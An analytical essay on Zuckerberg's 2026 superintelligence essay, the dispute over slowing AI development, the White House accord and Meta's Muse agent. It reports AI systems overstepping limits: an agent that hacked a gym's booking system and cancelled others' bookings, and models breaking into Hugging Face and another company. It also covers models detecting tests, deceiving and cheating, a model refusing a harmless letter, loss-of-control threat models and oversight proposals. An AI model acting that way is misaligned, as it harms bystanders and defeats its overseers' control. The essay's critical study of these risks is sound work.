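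This may well be right in the long run. In the meantime, an attacker needs only one unrepaired weakness, while a hospital can take months to update its systems. Zuckerberg seems to recognise this delay. He proposes that laboratories give the government early access to new models so that it can protect critical systems, and even "potentially some period of advantage" in using them. This would temporarily concentrate power for the sake of safety.

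He is more cautious about biology, where he calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than cybercrime. He wants governments to control physical materials more tightly and approve new treatments faster. If harmful examples begin to emerge, he writes, "then we should adjust our strategy".

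Newton's objection to this passage is the most serious that any critic made about misuse. Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle a harm that people cannot recover from by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. Waiting for examples of harm is a poor plan when the first one could be a disaster rather than something small. It is worst for open weights, because changing the policy later would not undo their release.

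The best defence of Zuckerberg is that restriction also hinders scientists, who use the same knowledge to develop cures, and may not stop a determined attacker, who could find a foreign model. Adam Thierer, writing in National Review, welcomed the essay as a "counter-perspective" to gloom and argued for allowing experiments and addressing problems as they arise, according to The Week's *Meta*. This approach has worked for many technologies, but it depends on the early problems being survivable, and wide distribution spreads dangerous capabilities along with useful ones. The balance of benefit and risk probably differs by field, and looks much better for finding software bugs than for designing pathogens.

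Austin also asks what happens when an agent is aligned to a person who values harassment or misinformation. Zuckerberg defines alignment as ensuring that agents share "a person's goals and values, not our company's", and complains that a model refused to help with a letter to school parents because it disapproved of standardised tests. He allows for "important legal and safety boundaries", but in practice the company or the government will have to draw them.

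An agent can also harm other people even when its user means no harm. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* describes an Australian man who asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes. To do so, the agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled other people's reservations.

### Loss of control

Newton complained that Zuckerberg redefines safety as a question of who holds power. That fairly describes his emphasis, but Zuckerberg also devotes two passages of the essay to the fear that AI could escape human control, and his answer to it is more unusual than the rest of the essay.

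Zuckerberg expects AI systems to improve themselves and competition to force every leading laboratory to let them. A self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else while running on a fraction of the world's computers, and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". He wants Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies to build enough computing capacity to stay in this race while the "significant majority" of intelligence works on people's own goals. Heath had not heard another head of a leading AI company put the problem this way, and called Zuckerberg's solution "less a plan to stop the race than a proposal to outbuild it".

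Zuckerberg's own figure makes the plan look difficult. Suppose self-improving AI gets 5 percent of the world's computing power and becomes 100 times more efficient, while everyone else's agents stay as they were. It then has 5 × 100 = 500 units of effective power against 95 for everyone else, or about 84 percent of the total. People's agents would keep a majority only if the self-improving system's share of computing power stayed below 1 in 101, or just under 1 percent. Such a small share is hard to reconcile with the "substantial amount" of computing power that Zuckerberg says each laboratory must give it.

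He could answer that developers would pass the improvements on to everyone's agents, which would restore the ratio of 5 to 95. This is a good reply as long as the developers understand the improvements and the system hands them over. But then the balance of power depends on people already controlling the system, when it was supposed to secure that control.

The argument from trust has a similar weakness. Zuckerberg is probably right that people will abandon an agent that loses their money or leaks their messages. But an agent could be reliable at such tasks and still behave differently when it had more power or believed nobody was watching. Coxon said models can already detect when they are being tested. Popularity is also a doubtful measure of whether a product serves its users' interests. Meta says 3.5 billion people use its services, but Frazier observes that social media coincided with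 a loss of agency and less socialising, the opposite of what Zuckerberg promised in a 2012 letter.

In the essay's most surprising passage, Zuckerberg writes that any AI engaged in recursive self-improvement is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals", and that this is "not inherently harmful by itself" if people keep the balance of power. The definition is questionable, since an AI could improve itself to pursue goals set by its developers. If he is right, he is proposing that laboratories knowingly run systems with goals of their own. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked what makes Meta think that anyone "could control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He wants governments to arrange a pause. Chan and Ortutay (2026) quoted Aguirre in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration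 the biggest AI risk* and noted that one of Meta's own models had recently hacked another company.

Wide distribution helps a little with loss of control. Many independent agents could notice a rogue system and defend against it, and Zuckerberg sensibly wants several laboratories whose models have different values, so that one flaw doesn't affect them all. The defence of Hugging Face supports him here, although it began after the break-in and the models involved were far short of superintelligence. The defending agents must also be under control, and distributing them doesn't ensure that.

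Zuckerberg's last safeguard is cooperation among laboratories, which he says should watch self-improving systems carefully and "coordinate and adjust appropriately" at "any indication of harmful behavior". He doesn't say who would judge the evidence or whether adjusting could mean stopping. Five weeks later, he declined to back the coordinated slowdown.

### What he asked of governments and laboratories

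The essay ends in policy. Zuckerberg's main requests are:

- Faster construction of data centres and power plants in the United States, with benefits for the towns that host them.
- Continued export controls on advanced chips.
- No policy that slows American model releases. Even a month's delay, he writes, could help foreign competitors.
- Early government access to partly trained models, along with technical staff from the laboratories, in place of a fixed review before release.
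- No restrictions on open models, including foreign ones, and fewer restrictions on training data.
- Protection for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
- Independent oversight of model releases at every leading laboratory.

Newton thought these proposals "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". Looser rules on training data would help Meta in its lawsuits with authors and artists, and distillation would let it learn from stronger rivals. His reading fits most of the proposals. It fits less well with the request to leave Chinese open models alone, since those compete directly with Meta's, or with the offer to provide the government with staff and early access, which would require Meta to give something up.

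Under the proposal for early access, a government that relied on a partly trained model could miss the abilities it most needed to find, because they may not appear until later in training. Zuckerberg concedes that when American laboratories are more than a few months ahead, taking longer "may lead to safer solutions", so his objection to delay depends on how close the competition is.

Zuckerberg applied the request for oversight to Meta first. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Heath called this a meaningful check but pointed out that Zuckerberg's special shares let him effectively decide who sits on the board.

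Other critics focused on Zuckerberg himself. Will Oremus of The Atlantic mocked him for posing as a critic of corporate power while running a $1.5 trillion company. Russell Brandom of TechCrunch argued that the harm done by Facebook is a central reason people are anxious about AI, and that Zuckerberg's refusal to acknowledge it makes them more nervous. These are good reasons to check his claims carefully, but they don't show which claims are wrong. Some people with no stake in Meta agreed with parts of the essay. Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, found Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch" but thought he was right about open-source AI, because people need shared tools to defend systems such as voting machines. Lane objected, however, that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its models.

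In his blog post *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Jeremy Daly rejected the idea that the only options are elite control and distribution by Meta. He listed alternatives, including independent audits, liability for harm and regulation of high-risk uses. Zuckerberg could accept several of these without giving up wide distribution, which suggests that the choice he presents is too narrow.

### What Meta has opened and what it has kept

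Meta's record on open weights is the easiest part of the essay to check. The company had moved away from openness in April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the first Muse Spark model was proprietary, unlike the earlier Llama models, although Zuckerberg promised that open ones would follow.

On the day he published the essay, Meta released the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. It is small enough to run on a personal computer, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets others use and modify it freely, even commercially. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta also promised to open a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks". Meta released that version on 15 October, about nine weeks later, as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now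 Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model.

Muse Spark Open is a substantial gift. It has 816 billion parameters and can run at home on two linked Apple Mac Studios, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Few households own two of these machines, but a university or small company could afford them. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), Lambert judged it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", though behind the best Chinese ones. By 3 December, Amazon's Ergo had overtaken it as the leading American open model, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

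The licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's. Its "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free, so Meta keeps some control over who may build a business on it. Meta also gave the model extra safety training and found that it met the company's thresholds for release. Safety training offers less protection in an open model than in a closed one, because anyone who can retrain the model can try to remove the safeguards.

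Three days before that release, Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it said matched ChatGPT and Claude. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, noted that Meta did not say then whether it would publish the weights. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, cited a Bloomberg report that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, soon said Meta does not usually open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Muse Wonder was still closed in early December.

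This does not quite contradict the essay. Zuckerberg promised to open "some" models, and he had once said on a podcast that a big enough change in capabilities might make openness unsafe (Fortune, 2025). The essay's "most dangerous scenario" is a lab that trains powerful models and keeps them for itself, which could mean refusing the public any access at all. Meta can keep a model closed and still put it inside products that billions of people use.

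But Wang's explanation weakens the argument that distributing AI widely makes it safer. If security is a reason to withhold Muse Wonder's weights, then some capabilities are too dangerous to give everyone in a form that Meta cannot control. Withholding the weights also means that the people who are supposed to check the power of the leading laboratories must use weaker models than the laboratories have, or rely on access that a laboratory can withdraw.

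In August, Dave Lee of Bloomberg wrote that Meta lacked an "all-powerful closed AI model" only because it had "failed to build a competitive one". Two months later, Meta said it had a competitive model and kept it closed, much as Lee had predicted. His cynicism doesn't explain why Meta also gave away Muse Spark Open that week. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gave commercial reasons for the return to open models, citing the rising cost of running AI and businesses' desire for control over the models they use.

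## The refusal to join a coordinated slowdown

On 15 September Zuckerberg declined to back a slowdown that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed three days earlier. Amodei wanted AI companies, and eventually governments, to agree on how fast the most capable models should improve. Zuckerberg answered that each company could take whatever time it needed on its own. Both men said they wanted safe models, but they disagreed about whether a company under competitive pressure will slow down when its competitors don't have to.

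### Amodei's plan

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. Anthropic had released figures on this in June. According to Quartz (2026), Claude accounted for more than 80 percent of code contributions at the company, and the median respondent in a survey of 130 employees estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. The survey relied on employees' guesses about their own productivity, and higher output may not speed up progress by the same factor.

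Amodei's other reason was the OpenAI breach of Hugging Face. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars but did not calculate the probability of such an attack.

The plan has three steps:

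1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
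3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other companies. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The second step requires other companies to agree, and he warned that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Antitrust law is the likely obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel.

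Amodei proposed that companies keep training models rather than pause, but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm it. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. He believed an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. That depends on whether the faults of today's models resemble those of much more capable ones, which nobody can yet check.

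### Who backed it and who opposed it

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on Saturday 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Amodei in supporting it.

They endorsed a general direction, though, and their support was conditional. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, pointed out that a leading company could in theory slow its own models at any time. The industry proposals instead depended on companies acting together and, to some extent, on regulation. OpenAI did decide on its own to postpone its public share sale until at least the following year while it continued its safety work. The delay may have been costly, but it didn't require OpenAI to train its models more slowly.

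The conditions reflected a familiar concern that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. Fortune (2026) reported this view from experts in July, when AI company employees asked the government for help in slowing down. The employees wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would bind every company at the same time, with a way to verify the slowdown.

President Trump opposed a slowdown, and the White House did not want to lose the American lead over China. The most prominent opponent in the industry was Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. He and Amodei spoke on 15 September at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference. Huang said a company should pause if it notices that a product is unsafe, but companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can", Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. He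 called the choice between speed and safety a false one.

Amodei told the same audience that companies were getting perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the value that existing AI could provide. If he is right, a slowdown would postpone fewer of AI's benefits than it might seem to, because businesses would still have years of work to do with the models they already had. It would still postpone some, including the medical discoveries he expects from more capable models.

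Huang has an obvious interest in a race to build AI, since it increases demand for chips. But the laboratories in front also stood to gain from an agreement that might preserve their lead, so questioning motives doesn't favour either side much.

### Zuckerberg's answer

Zuckerberg replied on X later that day without naming Anthropic or anyone else. Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that every laboratory has a duty and a reason to "move at the pace required to train its models safely", and can ensure this on its own. His position therefore allowed for slowing down in some cases, but he objected to making one company's caution depend on everyone else's.

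In the interview that Stern recorded on Friday 18 September and released on the night of the keynote, he similarly told her he saw no need for "some kind of industrywide coordination to not necessarily mess this up". He said a laboratory that sees problems should "just take the time that you need internally". Stern took this to mean that every AI company can police itself.

Stern had asked him whether AI will kill us. The answer she quoted is about procedure and gives no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. His phrase "not necessarily mess this up" leaves open that the industry could. But if a mistake could kill everyone, reasonable people might accept self-policing at a 1 percent chance of failure and refuse it at 40 percent, and "not necessarily" could mean either.

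The post on X gives five arguments for letting each company set its own pace. It also recommends independent evaluators, which Zuckerberg called "industry best practice". He wrote that Meta's AI laboratory already used them "in several areas" and that others could "just do this too". Amodei's first step also involves evaluators, but the two proposals differ in who decides what the evaluators see. A company that hires evaluators for areas of its choosing can keep them away from its most worrying work. Amodei's evaluators would have continuous access and would report incidents.

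### Customers

Zuckerberg's first argument is that people will not want agents that are misaligned with them or ignore their requests, so labs have a "strong natural incentive" to improve alignment. He added that trust and alignment were becoming the capabilities that distinguish agents, and that any lab that neglected them would fall behind.

The history of the technology partly supports him. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that helped make ChatGPT useful to the public, came partly from AI safety research. Companies adopted it eagerly because customers preferred the results.

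But customers can only punish failures they notice and care about, and the victims of a misaligned system may not be its customers. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's models when they broke into its systems. One of those models had not been released, so no customer could have abandoned it. Customers influence what a company sells much more than what it does during training and testing, and the summer's most serious incident happened during a test.

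Zuckerberg could reply that the behavior of one product affects how customers judge a developer's other products. A hospital deciding whether to give an agent access to its records will want to know whether the developer's other models have attacked anyone. This is a good reply when incidents become public quickly. But OpenAI's agents were using a German wiki for months before outsiders found out, so no customer could have held it against the company during that time.

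### Liability

Zuckerberg wrote that laboratories face "significant liability" if their models cause harm and so have a strong incentive to prevent it. Liability covers some people whom customers' choices don't protect, since someone who isn't a customer can still sue if an AI system harms them.

If an AI system caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as Amodei fears, most developers would go bankrupt long before they had compensated everyone, so liability gives them no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what they could pay for. If humanity went extinct, there would be no court or plaintiff. The law is also unsettled on how to divide blame for an autonomous agent's actions between its developer and its user.

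A defender of Zuckerberg might answer that a company can take precautions against the worst disaster without fearing it. The isolation and monitoring that prevent an ordinary break-in probably make a much larger one less likely too, so the threat of ordinary lawsuits could also protect people from much greater harm. This is partly right, but a company guided by liability alone would stop adding safeguards once another one cost more than the lawsuits it was likely to prevent, which could be well before everyone else was protected.

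Nick Reese, a former technology policy director at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan that people don't tolerate crashes of commercial aircraft, "but we do tolerate significant AI failures". Airlines have both incentives Zuckerberg describes, because passengers avoid dangerous carriers and crashes lead to lawsuits. Governments still certify aircraft, investigate accidents and ground planes. Commercial flying became very safe under pressure from customers, courts and regulators, so its record is weak evidence that customers and courts alone would have been enough.

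### Delaying alone

Meta delayed Muse for several months to make it safer and more secure. Zuckerberg wrote that the company did so without first asking its rivals to do the same. If Meta could do this, other companies can hardly say that competition prevents them from delaying too.

The example shows that a company can hold back a product, but Amodei's proposal mainly concerns how quickly the underlying models become more capable. Zuckerberg did not write that Meta had trained its models more slowly while it held Muse back. A company can postpone a launch and use the same months to build something more powerful. Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who leads the field. Meta lost some time in the market for consumer agents by delaying Muse, but a laboratory that stopped improving its models might also lose its best researchers and customers.

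Zuckerberg has a fairly strong reply in Anthropic's own history. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He also describes how one company's good practice can spread. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the firms they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he says those firms then become much more interested in it. He likens this to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Amodei therefore also relies on market incentives and on companies acting first, but unlike Zuckerberg, he thinks they are too weak to control the pace of development at its most dangerous stage.

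### Computing power

Zuckerberg also wrote that laboratories should commit "the significant majority" of their computing power to serving people "rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement". He said that Meta had made this commitment and that others could do the same.

This is the most concrete suggestion in the post, and it concedes something to Amodei, because Zuckerberg treats a race towards self-improving AI as a danger. His remedy is weak partly because it limits the share of computing that goes to self-improvement, not the amount. A company that gives 80 percent of its computers to the public and 20 percent to self-improvement can triple its computers, and with them the work on self-improvement, and still keep its promise. Meta plans to spend so much that even a small share could be a great deal of computing, and Zuckerberg expects self-improvement to bring efficiency gains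 on top of that.

An advantage of Zuckerberg's idea is that outsiders could measure how a company uses its computers more easily than whether a model has safe intentions. An auditor could check records of which jobs ran where, although someone would have to decide whether training the next version of Muse counted as serving people. If every laboratory accepted the same limit and let auditors check it, the result would be quite like the coordination he said was unnecessary.

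### Balance of power

The post ends with a short form of the balance-of-power argument from his August essay.

The argument does not fully answer Amodei, because rivals of similar strength can prevent any one of them from dominating but also give each other a reason to hurry. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War because neither was willing to fall behind. More laboratories of equal strength would make it less likely that one controls everything, but would also make it harder for all of them to agree to slow down.

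Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, argues that Meta is an odd advocate of dispersed power because it is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's computing power. He says Zuckerberg's safety plan amounts to giving everyone, good or evil, "something like a machine god in their pockets".

Zuckerberg's position is stronger when he applies it to the agreement. If a few leading companies set a speed limit together, they could use it to keep newcomers out, and whoever enforced the limit would gain a great deal of power. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let leading developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a smaller competitor could fairly read as a warning. He wants democratic governments and outside evaluators involved, which would reduce the danger of a private cartel, but a government could still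 use its new authority badly.

It is less clear that a slowdown would have hurt Meta, which in September was still behind the leading laboratories. A limit on only the most advanced models would have given it time to catch up, while a limit on everyone's rate of improvement would have kept it behind. It is therefore hard to explain Zuckerberg's refusal by commercial interest alone without knowing which kind of limit he expected.

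### An illustration with two laboratories

A small game-theory example makes the disagreement more precise. Laboratories A and B each decide whether to pause or continue. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei and the July letter describe roughly this situation, and one way out of it is an agreement that both sides can verify.

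Suppose that customers and courts impose a private cost, *c*, on any laboratory that continues. Continuing is then worth 4 − *c* if the other pauses and 2 − *c* if the other continues. Pausing is worth more in the first case when 3 > 4 − *c* and in the second when 1 > 2 − *c*, and both conditions simplify to *c* > 1. If *c* is above 1, each laboratory will pause without any agreement, as Zuckerberg expects. If it is below 1, each laboratory still does better by continuing, even if both have good intentions and share the same worries.

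*c* can be too low when laboratories harm outsiders. Suppose that each laboratory that continues causes expected harm of 5 to people outside the industry. If lawsuits make a laboratory bear a tenth of that harm, *c* is 0.5 and it continues. If they make it bear a quarter, *c* is 1.25 and it pauses, even though continuing would cause outsiders the same harm in both cases.

The leading companies' call for a joint slowdown is some evidence that *c* was low for them. If continuing had already been the worse choice for each of them, they would have had little need to ask for one. This evidence is not decisive, since a chief executive might call for coordination to impress the public or restrain a rival.

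The example also leaves out that real laboratories make this choice repeatedly. One might pause today to earn its rival's cooperation tomorrow, provided it can see what the rival is doing, which embedded evaluators would make easier. A Chinese laboratory outside the agreement could make a joint pause worth less than 3 to the American ones. Huang would presumably reject the numbers, because he doesn't think that moving fast makes products less safe.

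### The break-in by a Meta model

Meta's self-policing was tested before Zuckerberg wrote his post, when one of the company's own models broke into another company's systems in the summer of 2026. Chan and Ortutay mentioned the incident in their report on his August essay.

So the incentives Zuckerberg describes were already operating, and they did not prevent the break-in. This is only limited evidence against them, because OpenAI and Anthropic had similar failures and no system of rules prevents every accident. Zuckerberg's claim is also partly about what happens afterwards, when a laboratory sees a problem and takes the time to fix it.

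Meta's public response is little help in judging that. Zuckerberg's post does not mention the break-in, though it was an obvious place to describe how Meta had investigated its failure and what it had changed. He wrote about the delay to Muse and said he was proud of its "security foundations". Meta launched Muse about a month after Chan and Ortutay's report, and a more capable model, Muse Wonder, in October. Meta may well have corrected the fault by then, and some of the work during Muse's delay may have dealt with related problems. Outsiders would need to know what went wrong and whether Meta stopped any training or testing because of it.

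Amodei wrote that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and in the same passage he acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic. Such an admission gives outsiders something to check, though it doesn't show that a company is safe. Outsiders need this more when companies police themselves, because the public has no inspector to rely on, as it would under regulation.

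### The settlement with the states

Meta's settlement of about $18 billion with US states over harm to young users is a better test of liability because it shows how large the cost can be and how long it takes to arrive.

The sum is large even for Meta, at about 11 percent of its 2024 revenue. Zuckerberg has a point when he calls liability significant, and a board that has just approved a payment of that size will probably take the next legal warning more seriously.

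The timing is much less encouraging. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Meta's own researchers had found Instagram harmful to some teenage girls. Dozens of states sued in October 2023, and the settlement came later still. It comes to less than 4 percent of Meta's total revenue from 2021 through 2024, which was more than $500 billion. Companies also give less weight to costs that are years away. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, $18 billion due in five years is equivalent to about $11 billion today.

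Slow compensation may be acceptable when harm builds gradually and courts can still order changes. It is poorly suited to the internet-wide attack that Amodei fears could come within 6 to 12 months. By the time a court had assigned blame for such an attack, developers might have released several more generations of models.

The case also bears on Zuckerberg's claim about customers. Market pressure ought to work best when the people harmed are a company's own users, as the states alleged here, yet billions kept using Meta's services. They may have judged that the benefits were worth it, or stayed because their friends did. Researchers still disagree about how much social media harms teenagers, and a settlement is not a court finding of harm. But if the states were right about the harm, users' freedom to leave was not enough to prevent it.

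### From the White House accord to December

Within days of telling Stern that the industry did not need to coordinate, Zuckerberg was organising an industry agreement. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in the same week as Connect. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the House Speaker. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support. Five people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Zuckerberg was the chief architect.

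Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September after a lunch with technology executives. The one-page accord describes four layers of safety controls but sets no penalties or timetable. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised it as a voluntary commitment to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Six companies signed, including Meta, Google and OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

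Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the industry would ever do. This was consistent with his earlier positions. In August he had asked for independent oversight at every leading laboratory, and in September he had opposed coordination on speed, which the accord did not address. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord probably required little new of Meta, which had already given its directors a role in approving model releases.

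Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Yank-Jacobs called it toothless. In the two-laboratory example, a promise without penalties changes the result only if breaking it would damage a company's reputation. Breaking this one might, because the chief executives made it publicly and to a president who can make trouble for them. The accord could also become stronger, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

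Amodei was kinder about the accord than Yank-Jacobs. In his second essay, on 30 November, he wrote that it advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators of its own. He also welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents. The first of his three steps had therefore made some progress, and the third had made a small start. For the second, which included the limits on speed, he now turned to legislation. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, impose a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and set rules for pacing the most advanced models.

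Anthropic also set itself a small speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumed for the sake of argument that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, far less than the year or two that Amodei had in September hoped to gain.

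Lifland (2026) raised a different objection in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable.

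Anthropic's 14-day delay can support either side of the argument with Zuckerberg. The company slowed down without waiting for its rivals, as he said any laboratory could. But the delay was very short, as one would expect if a longer one would hurt a company acting alone. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also still wanted to pace development, but the main companies had not agreed on a common limit.

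By then, Meta's choices mattered more than they had in September. Yank-Jacobs argued in November that Zuckerberg's views might not have mattered while Meta lagged behind, but that Muse Wonder had made the company strong enough to pressure more cautious rivals. Amodei's method of leading by example depends on competitors copying good practice. If a strong competitor gains customers by moving faster, the others have a reason to copy its speed instead. In early December Meta had signed a voluntary accord that Zuckerberg had largely written, and remained free to set its own pace.

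## Muse, the agent offered as proof

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Fifteen days later, Zuckerberg called the agent the centrepiece of Meta's vision. Muse is Meta's closest product to the personal superintelligence he expects billions of people to use, so its record is the best available evidence on whether a Meta agent can reliably serve its user's goals.

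At launch, only adults in the United States could use Muse, by messaging it in its own app or in WhatsApp (Ortutay, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). It has a browser, a file system and a terminal, so it can write and run its own programs as well as visit websites (TechRepublic, *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*). It ran on Muse Spark, a model Meta had updated six days before the launch with improvements that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said would help with personal agents (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026).

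### Booking a table

Suppose a user wants dinner for four on Friday. Two company documents describe the parts of the process, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) and a longer technical post, *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, by the Meta engineer Sheasha (2026). Put together, they suggest that a booking would go roughly like this:

1. The user sends Muse a message, much as they would text a friend.
2. The message reaches the user's virtual machine, a walled-off portion of a computer in Meta's cloud that works like a separate computer. It holds the agent, its files and the credentials for any accounts the user has connected.
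3. Muse checks what it knows. With access to a calendar it can see whether Friday is free, and it may remember that one of the guests is vegetarian.
4. It looks for a table through a connector, which is a ready-made link to another company's service, or opens a restaurant's website and fills in the form. OpenTable is one of Meta's partners, according to Huamani and Ortutay.
5. Before anything goes out to the internet, a separate program called the Sentinel inspects it. The Sentinel can approve the request or ask the user for permission.
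6. If the restaurant wants a deposit, Muse asks the user to approve the payment. Link, a service from the payments company Stripe, then creates a card number that works only once, so the restaurant never sees the real one.
7. Muse reports back and adds the booking to a record of its actions that the user can read.

The user could do most of this without connecting any outside account, but Muse becomes more useful with each one they connect. People can link their email, calendar, bank and other services, and let Muse read their mail without letting it send any. Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

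Meta promises that Muse will check with the user before "sensitive actions" such as sending an email or making a purchase. A reservation without a deposit is neither, so Muse might make one without asking. Most people would find that convenient unless the restaurant charged them for not turning up.

### What Meta receives and keeps

Meta says it doesn't share a user's conversations, or the data on the virtual machine, with its advertising systems. Sheasha writes that limited data does leave the machine for inference (running the AI model) and telemetry (measuring how the product performs). Meta also trains its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out.

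TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined Muse's internal instructions and found that every hour the agent updates files on the user and on people mentioned in chats and emails it has read. The files cover how people met, what they argue about and the "tensions and alliances" in a social group. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026) reports that researchers whose work WIRED covered also found that Muse keeps a page for each contact. Those contacts may never have used Muse, so they had no chance to opt out.

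A good human assistant would remember much of this too, and Meta deserves credit for letting users read the files. Meta did not dispute TIME's findings, and said that users control what Muse remembers and can tell it to forget things. But when a user asks Muse to forget something, the original message may remain in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to mention that, which doesn't seem to help the user.

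Muse also sends Meta some of what it learns about people. Its instructions direct agents to remove identifying details and then share general lessons, such as when their prompts are most persuasive. Meta said it uses this information to improve the product and that one user's agent does not pass it directly to another's.

*Meta Muse Ranks Second in AI App Data Collection Comparison* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Muse's privacy disclosures list 31 types of data, the second-highest number among the AI apps that the security company Surfshark compared. The ranking is a weaker reason for concern than the hourly files because it counts types of data, not amounts, and an agent that runs errands needs more types than a chatbot.

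Meta has promised a version called Muse Confidential VM for later in 2026. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine with a key that only the user holds, so even Meta could not read what was on it. This would answer much of the privacy criticism and support Zuckerberg's claim to be putting power in people's hands. Confidential VM was not yet available when TIME published its article in October.

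### What Meta did before the launch

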